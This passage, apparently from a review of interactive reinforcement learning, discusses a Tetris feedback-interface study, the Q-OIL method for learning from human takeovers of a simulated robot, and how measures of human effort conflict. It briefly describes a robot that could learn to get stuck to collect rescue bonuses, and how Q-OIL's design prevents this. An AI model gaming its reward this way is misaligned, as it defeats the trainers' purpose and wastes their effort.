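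One group of 16 saw the ordinary game. A second group of 16 also saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement. The table shows training time, steps and feedback as multiples of the first group's averages.

| Measure | Ordinary game | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
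| Steps in training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Feedback given | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant for both graphs, but the differences in lines cleared were not, with p-values of 0.27 and 0.24. The paper's abstract states that showing performance improved the agents, but these figures do not support that claim.

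The uncertainty graph had a flaw that could explain why so much extra feedback did so little good. The program measured uncertainty by the distance from the current state to the three nearest states with feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. Suppose those distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is:

0.55 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5

If the trainer now presses either key, the current state becomes the nearest one with feedback, at a distance of 0. The three distances are then 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6, which lowers the bar by the same amount whether the trainer's judgement is right or wrong.

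Li and colleagues suspected that people were pressing keys just to lower the bar. To test this, they added random feedback to some of the steps that had none in the first group's records. When they did this for 25% of those steps, the retrained agents performed about as badly as those from the uncertainty group. Careless feedback could therefore have caused the poor results, but the test doesn't show that it did.

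The study defines engagement as the length of training and the amount and frequency of feedback. By that definition, the uncertainty graph clearly increased engagement. But someone who enjoys teaching can get the same score as someone who keeps pressing keys only because of the graph. Participants could stop at any time, so they probably didn't find the extra work unbearable, but that doesn't show the work was useful. Measuring the burden would require asking participants how tiring or frustrating they found it.

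The performance graph looks more promising because people can't improve the score with careless key presses. The group that saw it also gave about 20% less feedback per minute than the first group, judging by the averages. Its members may have spent more time checking whether their training had worked.

Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Knox and others in which the agent was designed to behave worse when its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents performed worse, so increasing the amount of feedback is a poor aim by itself.

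### When a person takes over

A trainer working with a physical robot often steps in and controls it herself. This is a strong form of informative advice because she supplies a whole series of actions and the robot can't ignore them. Her intervention also suggests that something went wrong just before she took over.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over control. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks, in 24 training runs. People controlled roughly 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps, or about 1,700 steps per run. A single takeover covers many steps but would count as only one interaction.

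People tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they took over, so they did not behave like the teacher in mistake correcting. They seem to tolerate a clumsy movement if the robot is still making progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated trainer that becomes more likely to take over when the value of the robot's situation has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps. They used it to rank six learning algorithms, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. A simulated trainer that reacted to single bad actions matched less well. They tuned the new model on human data, so testing it with other people and tasks would give stronger evidence for it.

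The people's corrections were often imperfect, and were worse than both a fully trained robot's actions and people's demonstrations. Some also followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as something worth trying. It adds a bonus to the reward for the corrected steps and mildly encourages the robot to copy them.

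A simple bonus could teach the robot to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. Suppose the bonus is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot makes a bad move that leads to a takeover on the next step. Ordinary learning would pass the discounted bonus back to the bad move, raising its value by 0.9.

Q-OIL avoids this with two sets of value estimates. One learns only from the task's reward. The other adds the bonus for a corrected step but takes all later values from the first, so the bonus never raises the value of the bad move that came before. As the robot needs less help, people take over less often and bonuses make up a smaller share of its experience. The influence of the advice therefore fades with the need for it, whereas in probabilistic policy reuse it fades on a fixed schedule.

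Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, with less human effort. But someone still has to watch the robot throughout training to notice when it gets stuck.

### Why different measures favour different methods

Bignold and colleagues name time and skill as the two main barriers to human advice. The number of interactions doesn't directly measure either. In the Tetris study, the group with the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but its agents scored lowest.

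The invented figures below show how much the measures can conflict. Suppose four trainers teach the same robot in different ways and rate their mental effort from 0 to 10.

| Way of advising | Interactions | Minutes | Mental effort | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending actions at will | 200 | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| Writing two rules | 2 | 12 | 8 | 85% |
| Answering the robot's questions | 40 | 20 | 2 | 75% |
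| Taking over when it gets stuck | 15 | 60 | 6 | 95% |

Of the four ways of giving advice, writing rules needs the fewest interactions, recommending actions takes the least time, answering questions is the easiest for the person, and taking over control produces the best-performing robot. Which method looks best therefore depends on which of these measures a researcher reports.

The right choice depends on what the trainer can spare and how well the robot has to perform. If it must succeed nine times in ten, only the last method is good enough. If a 75% success rate is enough, answering questions may be less of a burden on the trainer than the 20 minutes suggest, because she can do other things until the robot asks, which she can't do while waiting to take over.

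It would be fairer to train each robot to the same success rate before comparing the trainers' time. The trainer who recommended actions might need only a few more minutes to get the robot to 85%, or might never manage it, and the table doesn't show which.
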